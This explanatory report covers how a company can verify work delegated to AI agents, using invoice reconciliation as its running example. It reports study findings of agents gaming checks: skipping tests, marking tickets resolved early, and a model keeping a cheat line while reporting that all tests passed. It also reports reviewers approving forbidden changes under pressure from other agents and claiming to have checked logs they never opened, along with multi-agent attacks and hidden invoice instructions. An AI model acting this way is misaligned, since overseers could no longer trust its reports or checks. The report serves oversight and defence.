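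An accurate credential can go out of date. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) ties an agent's certificate to its model version and to a hash of its list of skills and tools. If the list changes, the hash no longer matches and the agent loses access. But for closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, including the name, version and interface. A vendor could change how its invoice-reading tool works without changing that description, and the certificate would remain valid. Changes to the agent's memory can also affect the agent's work without changing the hash.

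Prakash proposes labeling every quality claim by its source: the agent itself, the system that ran it, a third party, or an outside benchmark. A delegator could then ignore what agents claim about themselves. To judge a third-party claim, the delegator would still need to know whether the issuer is credible, how recent the assessment is, and which tasks it covers. Prakash's system doesn't yet include a way to determine these things.

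An issuer paid by the operators it certifies has a reason to be lenient. A second organization could certify the issuer, but then the furniture maker would have to trust that organization. The furniture maker can learn more from the issuer's track record, by comparing certified error rates with the errors its own bookkeepers find. If an issuer certified an agent at a 1% error rate and the bookkeepers found ten errors in a random sample of 100 invoices, the furniture maker should first check that the operator hasn't changed the agent's configuration since the test. If it hasn't, and the invoices are of the kind the issuer tested, the company has good reason to discount that issuer's other credentials too.

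## Checking a result before accepting it

Test results and credentials describe an agent's earlier work. Once the accounting agent has returned the 1,000 invoices, the furniture maker can also check the amounts in them. The methods of checking differ mainly in what they require.

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Repeating the work | A second worker, all the inputs and about as much effort as the original job |
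| A cheaper check | A property of the right answer that is easier to check than the answer is to produce |
| Tests | Written conditions that a right result must meet |
| Formal proof | An exact statement of what the delegator wants |
| Comparing several agents | Agents that make different mistakes |
| Review by a model or person | A reviewer who looks at the work and can recognize an error |

### Repeating the work

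The company can have someone else reconcile the invoices and then compare the two sets of amounts. This works for almost any task with a definite answer, but it roughly doubles the cost. If the two amounts for an invoice differ, at least one is wrong, and someone has to check the documents to find out which.

Even if the amounts match, both may be wrong in the same way. Suppose the accounting agent took "reconcile" to mean "compare with the purchase order alone". A second run of the same agent will probably interpret the instruction the same way and produce €10,200 again. More runs won't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time, as models did on some questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. A repeat is more informative if a different worker does it, starting from the original documents rather than the first worker's notes.

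### Checks that cost less than the work

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A standard example is the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose an agent returns a matrix C and claims that it is the product of A and B. Freivalds' algorithm, named after Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks the claim without redoing the multiplication:

1. Choose a random column r of zeros and ones.
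2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if steps 2 and 3 give different results.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent returns 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), step 2 gives (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94), so the check catches the error. If r is (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), because the zero removes the column that contains the error. The second number in r is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so one round misses this error half the time.

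A correct product always passes. If C has a wrong entry in column j, then whatever the other numbers in r are, steps 2 and 3 can agree in that entry's row for at most one of the two possible values of the j-th number. A round therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. For 20 rounds, that is less than one in a million.

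Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. One round of the check takes about three million steps, so 20 rounds take about 6% as many steps as the multiplication. The receiving system must choose r after the agent has returned C, because an agent that knew r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C and still pass.

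No similar formula exists for reading delivery notes, but an agent can make its answers easier to check by returning evidence with them. Computer scientists call a program that does this a certifying algorithm. If the accounting agent gives each invoice's delivered quantity and the line where it found it, a bookkeeper can look at that line and multiply 1,020 by €8.50 without searching three documents.

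A simple check can also reveal damage outside the task. The total marked as paid in the ledger should not fall when the accounting agent writes its results, but at 11:00 it fell by €48,000. A program could have detected this by adding up one column before and after the write.

### Tests and incomplete specifications

Software developers rely heavily on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare what it does with what it should do. Tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only the conditions someone wrote down. If those conditions leave out part of what the delegator wants, a wrong result can pass every test.

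Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents and found 6,623 reports of failures in delegated work. One of their 23 categories covers agents that appear to succeed without meeting the user's real aim. In two examples, the agent met the stated condition. One agent was asked to make failing tests pass and marked the tests to be skipped. Another, which a company measured by how quickly it resolved customers' support requests, learned to mark requests as resolved before the customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

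This category made up only 1.9% of the reports, but that doesn't show how often it happens, because users can't report failures they never notice. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Across the categories, participants generally expected the failures they rated as more severe to be harder to notice (rank correlation of −0.61). For this kind of failure, as for false reports, they tended to propose checking the agent's output by hand.

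Tests are even less reliable if the agent can work around them. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), models took over work from a weaker model that had already cheated or made false claims. Five leading models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat.

In one takeover, a faulty test expected the answer 9 where the right answer was 0, and the earlier model had added a line that returned 9 for exactly that input. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized that 9 was wrong, but it kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and told the team why one test now failed. A receiving system can guard against edited tests by running its own copy, but here that copy would have contained the same mistake.

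The furniture maker's tests could have a similar gap. A test that allows any amount up to the invoice total would pass row 417 at €10,200, just as a permission rule would. A test that checks only the batch would miss the twelve erased payments.

### Formal proof and evidence files

A test covers particular cases, while a formal proof can cover every case a proposition applies to. The receiving system doesn't need to trust the agents that wrote the proof, as with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but someone still has to state the right proposition.

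Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, explains why it is hard to prove that a program meets its requirements, using a project at Amazon that measures how much memory groups of servers use. One requirement is that the program follow a chain of outdated components to all their replacements but count each group of servers only once, even if several routes lead to the same replacement. This is simple to understand but tedious to write in exact mathematical form, and Matsakis expects programmers to leave that to an agent, whose version then needs checking too. Other requirements, such as displaying a warning "in a prominent fashion", may have no mathematical version. Proofs also take time, and people won't wait for one if the delay would do more harm than the mistake it would prevent.

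For requirements like these, Matsakis proposes *evidence files*. The agent judges whether the work meets a requirement, then writes a file that lists the inputs it relied on and explains its reasoning. Each time the project changes, an automatic check confirms that the file exists and its listed inputs are accurate. The check can't evaluate the reasoning, but if an input has changed, it fails and the agent has to reconsider. Other agents can review the reasoning later, and as models improve, these reviews may find mistakes the first agent missed.

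In the invoice case, the evidence file for row 417 would list the purchase order, the invoice and the delivery record. Suppose the agent correctly read 1,200 in the delivery record and the warehouse then changed the count to 1,020. The record would no longer match the evidence file, so a check just before 18:00 would stop the payment.

If the agent misread 1,020 as 1,200, a program could catch the error by comparing the quantity in the file with the number in the warehouse's database. But if the delivery record were a scanned page, the program could confirm only that the agent had cited the right page.

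### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

All of these methods work better on small, well-defined results. Tomašev and colleagues build on this by proposing contract-first decomposition, in which the delegator splits a task according to how each part will be checked. If verifying a part would be too subjective, expensive or complicated, the delegator splits it again, until every part matches an available check, such as a test or a formal proof. The contract for each part specifies that check before the work begins.

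The furniture maker could split each reconciliation like this:

| Part | Check |
|---|---|
| Find the agreed price | A program looks it up in the purchase order |
| Read the delivered quantity | A second agent or a bookkeeper reads the same line |
| Calculate the amount | A program multiplies price by quantity |
| Settle any exception, such as a promised replacement | A bookkeeper reviews the decision |

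The bookkeeper can then concentrate on the exceptions and unclear delivery records. The split also shows which part went wrong. For invoice 417, an error in the second part makes the amount wrong even if the other parts are correct.

Some parts of a task remain hard to verify no matter how finely the delegator divides them. For these, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a trusted outside auditor, or several agents that each earn a reward if their answer matches the majority's. This reward encourages the agents to agree, but they may agree on a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that a check can be wrong, so their contracts withhold payment for a period when the delegator can dispute the result.

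### What an imperfect reviewer lets through

If no program can decide whether a result is right, a model or person has to review it. Zhu and Cai recommend that the reviewer compare the state of the environment with the delegator's objective, instead of asking the model that did the work whether it succeeded. Checking the agent's report against its own records isn't enough, because even a perfect version of FaithDetector would pass a truthful report of a wrong amount.

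Suppose that 100 of 1,000 results are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 90% of wrong results but also rejects 5% of good ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Good results | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| All results | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Of the 865 accepted results, 10 are wrong, or about 1.2%. In general, if w is the share of results that are wrong, c the share of wrong results that the reviewer catches and f the share of good results that the reviewer rejects, then

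share of accepted results that are wrong = w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)].

The same reviewer leaves very different error rates behind depending on the quality of the work:

| Wrong before review | Wrong among accepted results | Good results among rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3% | 11% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 85% |

With a very good agent, most rejections are false alarms. This is a problem if a person has to look at each one. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people stop paying attention to alarms that are constant and often false.

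A catch rate of 90% may also be optimistic for a model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral toward another. Each model disagreed with the majority of 100 people on 28% to 36% of the items. People also disagree with each other on many of these items, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer among the best. On an easier labeling task, Wu and colleagues found that people's labels matched those of their model judges for 82.5% of 40 messages. The furniture maker could measure its own reviewer's catch rate by adding known errors to the results under review, as long as none of those errors reach the ledger.

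A second reviewer who misses 10% of errors independently of the first would let through only one of the ten remaining wrong results. If the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first, all ten would get through.

### Why agents agree on wrong answers

The benefit of a vote also depends on independence. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

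0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%.

If three agents each fail 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority fails to get the right answer 2.8% of the time. If the three always make the same errors, the majority still fails 10% of the time, and two of the agents add nothing.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Suppose that in 40% of cases all three agents are right or wrong together, and that in the other 60% their errors are independent. The majority then fails 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2.8% = 5.7% of the time. The correlation between any two agents' errors in this example is 0.4, close to the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured among the nine models.

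Kohli converts such a correlation into a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the formula is

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 were worth only 9 / 4.13 = 2.2 independent votes, even though they came from seven model families. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

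*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that under a common statistical model of correlated errors, adding voters can't eliminate every wrong majority. In that model, each agent's chance of error depends partly on a factor that affects all of them, such as how misleading a question is. If agents are right 90% of the time and the shared factor accounts for half of the variation, an unlimited number of them would still produce a wrong majority 3.5% of the time, which is more often than three equally accurate independent agents would.

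Other measurements also show substantial correlation, but they differ on whether a panel does better than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't identify which one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel that checked product labels for online shops did better than any of its members, although its 21 configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

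**Mixing model families.** Combining models from different developers can make their errors less correlated, but not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer. It also found stronger correlations between more accurate models, so the problem may get worse as models improve. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them.

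Lower correlation doesn't always mean fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation ρ, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time if their errors overlap as much as possible. Using a checker from a different model family can reduce this overlap, but lower accuracy can cancel out the benefit.

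Gorbett and colleagues tested this with pairs of open-weight models, using classifiers that infer from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%).

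Choosing models by how they behave may work better than choosing them by developer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diverse behavior with other equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest improvement was 4.3 fewer per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam. On that benchmark, the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right majority answers and left 5.5 more questions without a majority. That is a good trade for the furniture maker, which can send undecided invoices to a bookkeeper but may pay invoices that the models judged wrongly.

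For invoice 417, different sources of information would probably help more than different models. Two agents that read the same smudged delivery note could both misread the figure as 1,200. If one of them used the warehouse's stock records instead, the smudge would not affect its answer.

**Finding shared errors without the right answers.** Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors when no one knows the truth. The furniture maker could ask two models, in separate questions, whether it owes at least €10,000 on invoice 417 and whether it owes less. Exactly one of these is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. In the tests, this caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, depending on the data. It can't catch the rest, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

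### Reviewers in a team

Other agents can also influence a reviewer. Wu and colleagues tested this by putting a model in charge of a software project's tests, with instructions not to change them. A scripted teammate asked it to approve disabling a required test, and in some runs other teammates backed the request. In a second task, the model directed a patient's care after three failed attempts to insert a breathing tube. A teammate asked for a fourth, which the emergency protocol forbade.

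The table shows how often four model and task combinations approved, by the number of teammates who backed the request.

| Task and model | 1 teammate | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 43% | 48% | 43% |
| Software, Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 6% | 3% | 11% |
| Hospital, GLM-5.3 | 19% | 28% | 28% | 42% |
| Hospital, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 42% | 33% | 22% |

Opus 5.5 approved the request about twice as often when other agents supported it, even though they added no information about whether it was safe. Adding more supporters made little further difference. With one requester and 15 neutral teammates, Opus 5.5 approved only 8% of the time, so the increase came from support for the request rather than the size of the team. The trends for Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved the software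 change. A company could reduce this pressure by showing the reviewer the request and the evidence but not other agents' opinions.

Some reviewers also skipped material when they had a lot to check. In another of the experiments, each teammate submitted a test log, and one had deleted entries from its log to hide a forbidden change. Wu and colleagues counted a "false all-clear" when the reviewer left logs unopened, failed to report the deletion and still made a claim about every log. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave no false all-clears with up to four teammates, but gave them in 21% of runs with eight and 74% with sixteen. In one run, Opus 5.5 opened four of sixteen logs and cited specific entries in one it hadn't opened. Astra and Sol opened all sixteen logs in every run.

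The amount of work, not the number of teammates, caused the false all-clears. With four teammates and 16 sets of changes to review, the two Claude models gave false all-clears in 27 of 56 runs, but with 16 teammates and only four sets, they gave none in 16 runs. Across the five leading models, reviewers reported the deletion in all 186 runs in which they opened the altered log. The receiving system should therefore give each reviewer a small batch and use the tools' own records to confirm that the reviewer opened every item.

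### When nobody checks the whole

Dividing the work can also leave nobody to check the combined result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In each team, a manager agent split the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent.

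Teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview built programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two other models. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's results when working alone are therefore a poor guide to how a team will do, and so are a team's results on a different task.

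Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to discover that it missed patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as another agent's job. This may be a side effect of training agents to stay within their assigned tasks, which is usually desirable.

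Ordinary reviews by a dedicated reviewer, another team member or the manager did not reliably close the gap, and neither did reviews with explicit instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In the remedy that worked best, the manager wrote a document stating what the whole system had to achieve, and one agent became the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it.

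The table gives the estimated improvement over an ordinary team in the sepsis task, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that improvement disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Additional sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
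| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 62% |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |

The gain from the group chat is small enough to be due to chance. The lead seems to help mainly by getting someone to check and repair the whole program. The document has little effect on checking and probably makes agents more cautious in their own parts. In the recommender task, the combination again worked best, but differences in checking explained the gap less clearly. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams of other models may respond differently.

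The furniture maker could use the same arrangement with contract-first decomposition. The document would be an acceptance specification for the whole ledger, and one agent would be responsible for meeting it. That agent would also need permission to stop the 18:00 payment run, since otherwise it could find the €48,000 error but be unable to prevent the payment.

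## Proofs and audits of how the work was done

Checking the amounts in the ledger doesn't show which model produced them or which agents handled them. If the furniture maker hired the accounting agent because of a test result, the model matters because the accounting firm may have tested one model and then run a cheaper one. Anyone tracing a wrong amount to its source also needs to know which agents handled it.

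### Who could change the work unnoticed

The *host* of an agent, the company whose computers run it, can alter its instructions or replace its output. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. The model often runs on another company's servers, and that company can save money in ways a customer could hardly notice from the text alone. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several, such as using a smaller model, storing its weights less precisely, dropping part of the input, reducing its reasoning budget or reusing an earlier answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service between the customer and the provider could substitute a cheaper model, and that an attacker could change the text in transit.

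There are three main ways to prove where an output came from.

| Method | What it shows | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | A particular program ran in a protected part of a chip | The chip maker and the protection |
| Authenticated web session | A particular server sent this reply to this request | The server and a notary |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produces this output from this input | The cryptography |

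### Attested hardware

Some chips can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the computer's owner can't read or change. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The signed hash is called an *attestation*. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program.

This method adds little running time. Grigor and colleagues estimate that a model takes at most 1.3 times as long in such an environment. But the customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and attackers have found ways to extract keys from protected hardware. In addition, the accounting firm can attest only to programs it runs itself. If its agent calls a proprietary model over the internet, the model's provider would have to supply the attestation.

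The firm could instead route its calls through an attested proxy, a small program running in protected hardware that forwards each request and signs a record of the exchange. Everything passes through the proxy in plain text, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data such as market prices.

### Authenticated web sessions and VET

For confidential calls, Grigor and colleagues use *web proofs*, which show that a particular server sent a particular reply. They work in four steps:

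1. The agent's software and an independent notary together open an encrypted connection to the model provider's server. Neither can complete the session alone.
2. The software sends its request and receives the reply. The notary can't read either one.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which fixes its contents without revealing them.
4. The software shows the customer parts of the exchange, leaving out passwords and other secrets. The customer checks those parts against the notary's signature.

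Web proofs are one component of VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), the paper's system for authenticating an agent's output. Each agent has an *Agent Identity Document*, which lists its model and tools and how to verify each one. For a web proof, the document gives the server's address and the notary's public key. The agent's identity is a hash of the whole document, so it changes if the agent switches models. A customer accepts an output only if every step behind it has a valid proof of the kind listed in the document.

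A VET proof is only as strong as its weakest component. If the agent reads prices through an attested proxy and calls its model with web proofs, someone who can break either one can forge the agent's output.

Grigor and colleagues measured the delay for short messages, in seconds per message:

| Model | Direct call | Attested proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
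| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

These models are no longer current, but the extra time depends on the length of the conversation rather than the size of the model. It grows because each request repeats the whole conversation. The paper describes the slowdown as typically less than threefold. That was true for first messages, but by the 32nd message the slowdown exceeded threefold for four of the five models. An agent can limit the growth by summarizing earlier messages or starting a new conversation for each invoice. However, the notaries in the test handled at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, so a scanned delivery note might not fit.

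Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that attaches a proof to every trade. It fetches market data through an attested proxy and uses web proofs for the model calls that determine what it buys. A decision took 5.8 seconds with a web proof and 4.2 seconds with a proxy, which makes little difference for an agent that trades only occasionally.

VET protects the furniture maker against the accounting firm, but not against the model's provider. If the provider secretly substitutes a smaller model, the web proof is still valid because the reply did come from the provider's server. The host can still present an old proof as new, because VET doesn't yet prove when a session took place. It can also run the agent ten times and hand over only the answer it likes best, with a valid proof.

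### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference covers the model's calculation itself. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes them. For each answer it then proves that

y = F(W, x, r),

where y is the answer, F the model's calculation, W the committed weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the provider didn't choose. The customer can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing else about them, it is a *zero-knowledge proof*.

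Roughly, the prover turns the calculation into a very large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. The verifier then tests random combinations of the equations, and a false value is extremely unlikely to satisfy them. Freivalds' check on a matrix product uses the same principle.

In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues considered such proofs practical only for small models. Proving has since become much faster. *zkLLM*, a 2024 system, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second on one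 GPU. By default, though, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows a passage of text.

Producing the proofs still takes far longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it proves. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to process the same input. If each of the 1,000 invoices took 4,096 tokens, Sable would need almost 26 hours on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents per invoice, or $64 in total. The proofs would take up about 130 gigabytes, and checking them on one processor core would take more than five hours.

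Sable's proofs also leak information about the model's weights. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so the method suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are smaller, at about 19 megabytes per request.

Both systems also change the model. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result, but ordinary inference rounds numbers differently depending on the hardware and how many requests run together. Solberg therefore replaced Qwen2.5-32B with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, this version's top-ranked next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. A provider has to serve the whole-number version to prove its answers, so the furniture maker would have to test that version separately.

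Song's design avoids the change by running the ordinary model and proving only a random sample of its calculations. If at least half of the calculation is wrong, each sample has at least a 50% chance of catching an error, so 20 independent samples would all miss less than once in a million times. But at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% increases the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by 6.6. So far Song has produced complete proofs only for much smaller models than FlashProve handles.

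### A faithfully run model can still be wrong

Suppose the accounting firm proves every step of its work on invoice 417. The proof shows that the agreed model, with the agreed instructions, received the invoice and the delivery record and answered "€10,200". The model misread 1,020 as 1,200, but the proof is still valid because the model did produce that answer. A proof that y = F(W, x, r) can't show that y is the amount the company owes.

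The inputs can also be wrong. Song states that the system does not guarantee that tool outputs are true. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier zero-knowledge systems prove only a single model call, so a provider that also runs the agent's tools could make up the tools' results. Even if every tool result is genuine, the hinge supplier's invoice may contain a hidden instruction. The proof would then confirm that the model received the instruction and produced the answer the supplier wanted.

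A proof of execution is most useful together with evidence of competence. If the furniture maker has found a 1% error rate when testing a configuration, proof that the same configuration did the job lets the company apply that rate to the job. Like an execution trace, the proof can also show whether the text of all 1,000 invoices reached the model, but not whether the model compared the invoices with the delivery records.

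### A signed record of each handover

When several agents share a task, the furniture maker also needs to know which of them introduced an error. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that records every handover. The protocol is designed for teams without an orchestrator, in which each agent does part of a task and decides which agent gets the rest.

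Suppose the furniture maker sends the invoice job to the accounting agent, which asks another company's reading agent to read the delivery notes. The reading agent returns the quantities, and the accounting agent calculates the amounts. This takes four messages, numbered from 0 to 3. Message 2, from the reading agent, would look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task identifier | November invoices |
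| Time | 9:42 |
| Step number | 2 |
| Deadline | 11:30 |
| Sender | Reading agent |
| Receiver | Accounting agent |
| Result of this step | Invoice 417: 1,200 hinges delivered |
| Remaining work | Calculate the amounts owed |
| Allowed agents | Accounting agent, reading agent |
| Hash of the previous message | Hash of message 1 |

The reading agent hashes the whole message and signs the hash with its private key. It then adds the message and signature to the record so far and sends everything to the accounting agent.

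The signature shows that the reading agent reported 1,200 hinges, and the hashes prevent anyone from rewriting the record unnoticed. After someone discovers the overpayment, the reading agent's owner might claim that the agent reported 1,020. The owner could sign a new version of message 2, but its hash wouldn't match the hash of the original, which the accounting agent included in message 3.

**The receiver's checks.** Before accepting a handover, the receiving agent checks that:

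1. the sender's signature is valid (it can also check every earlier signature and hash);
2. the sender and receiver are the ones named in the message, and both are allowed to work on the task;
3. the user signed the original request, and nobody has changed its identifier, deadline or list of allowed agents;
4. the deadline hasn't passed, and the time and step number are plausible;
5. it hasn't already accepted this step of this task.

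If any check fails, the agent rejects the message. Laws and colleagues recommend checking the whole record at every handover, because this takes almost no time compared with the model calls.

After the task ends, an auditor can recheck every signature and hash. It also checks that the receiver of each message is the sender of the next, that the times are in order, and that the last message delivers a result to the user. If every check passes, the auditor gives a language model a summary of what each agent received, did, reported and passed on. The model then labels one agent as malicious.

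**Assigning blame.** The number of agents the auditor blames depends on what it finds.

| Finding | Agents blamed |
|---|---|
| An agent signed a message that breaks a rule, such as one with a changed deadline | That agent |
| An agent signed two different messages for the same step | That agent |
| A signature or hash fails at a handover, or the task stalls there | Both agents at that handover |
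| All signatures and hashes are valid, but the content looks malicious | The agent named by the language model |

The auditor blames both agents for a failed handover because it can't tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver falsely accused the sender. Laws and colleagues prove that at least one of them must be malicious if every message between honest agents arrives unchanged and on time. If the network fails, the auditor could blame two honest agents. Over many tasks, a reputation system could identify an agent that keeps appearing in failed handovers with different partners.

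### What the integrity theorem guarantees

The protocol's main theorem is that an attacker with realistic computing power has almost no chance of getting the auditor to accept either of two kinds of false record about an honest agent. In the first, the agent appears to have signed a message it never signed, and in the second, the agent's message follows a different message from the one it really followed. The attacker would have to forge a signature or find two messages with the same hash, and the theorem assumes that both are practically impossible. It also assumes that each public key belongs to the agent it is registered to. The wider analysis assumes honest users, a trusted auditor and malicious agents that don't work together.

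As with a signed agent card, none of this shows that a signed statement is true. The agent that reads the note can sign the wrong figure, "1,200 hinges", either out of malice or because it honestly misread the note.

If malicious agents could work together, two neighboring agents could both sign the same false account of their work, and every later check would succeed. This could happen without their owners planning it, for example if the same hidden instruction in the hinge invoice took over both the reading agent and the accounting agent.

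### Testing the attacks and the auditor

Laws and colleagues tested 13 attacks on teams of four agents. They used 20 tasks with five trials each and chose one agent at random to be malicious. Each task split the necessary information among the agents, so none could solve it alone. They ran the attacks with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and with Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model.

Five of the attacks aimed to produce a wrong answer. The table shows how often they succeeded without the protocol, counting only runs that reached the malicious agent on tasks the team had solved without an attacker. The last column shows how often the auditor then blamed the right agent (its recall) in the GPT-6.1 Sol runs.

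| Type of attack | Success, GPT-6.1 Sol | Success, Qwen3.8-27B | Auditor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the user a false answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Getting another agent to give a false answer | 86% | 91% | 99% |
| Passing on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% | 83% |
| Changing the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Altering the record of earlier work | 43% | 56% | 100% |

The percentages for Qwen3.8-27B are rough because each is based on only about 19 to 25 runs. The model solved 38 of 100 runs without an attacker, and the malicious agent took part in about half to two-thirds of the matching runs.

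Other attacks wasted resources or extracted private information. One made GPT-6.1 Sol teams process 7.7 times as much input, and another got agents to reveal 94% of the relevant earlier tasks in their memory.

Across all 13 attacks, the auditor's recall averaged 98% and its precision 83%. Precision is the share of blamed agents that were malicious, counted as zero if the auditor missed the malicious one. The signature and hash checks caught four of the attacks while the task was still running, including changes to the task and to the record. They always blamed two agents, one of them innocent, so their precision was 50%. In the other nine attacks, the language model always blamed a single agent and was right about 97% of the time.

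The 83% recall for false intermediate results matters most for ordinary delegation, because a wrong hinge count is that kind of error. These errors are probably harder to catch because each agent had information the others lacked. A false statement about that information can look reasonable to an auditor that sees only the messages.

### What the auditor's score leaves out

In their prompt, Laws and colleagues tell the auditor that exactly one agent is an adversary and require it to name one, even if none is obviously malicious. This makes its job much easier than deciding whether an attack took place. If it guessed at random among four agents, it would be right a quarter of the time, and more often if it could rule out some that had taken no part in the task.

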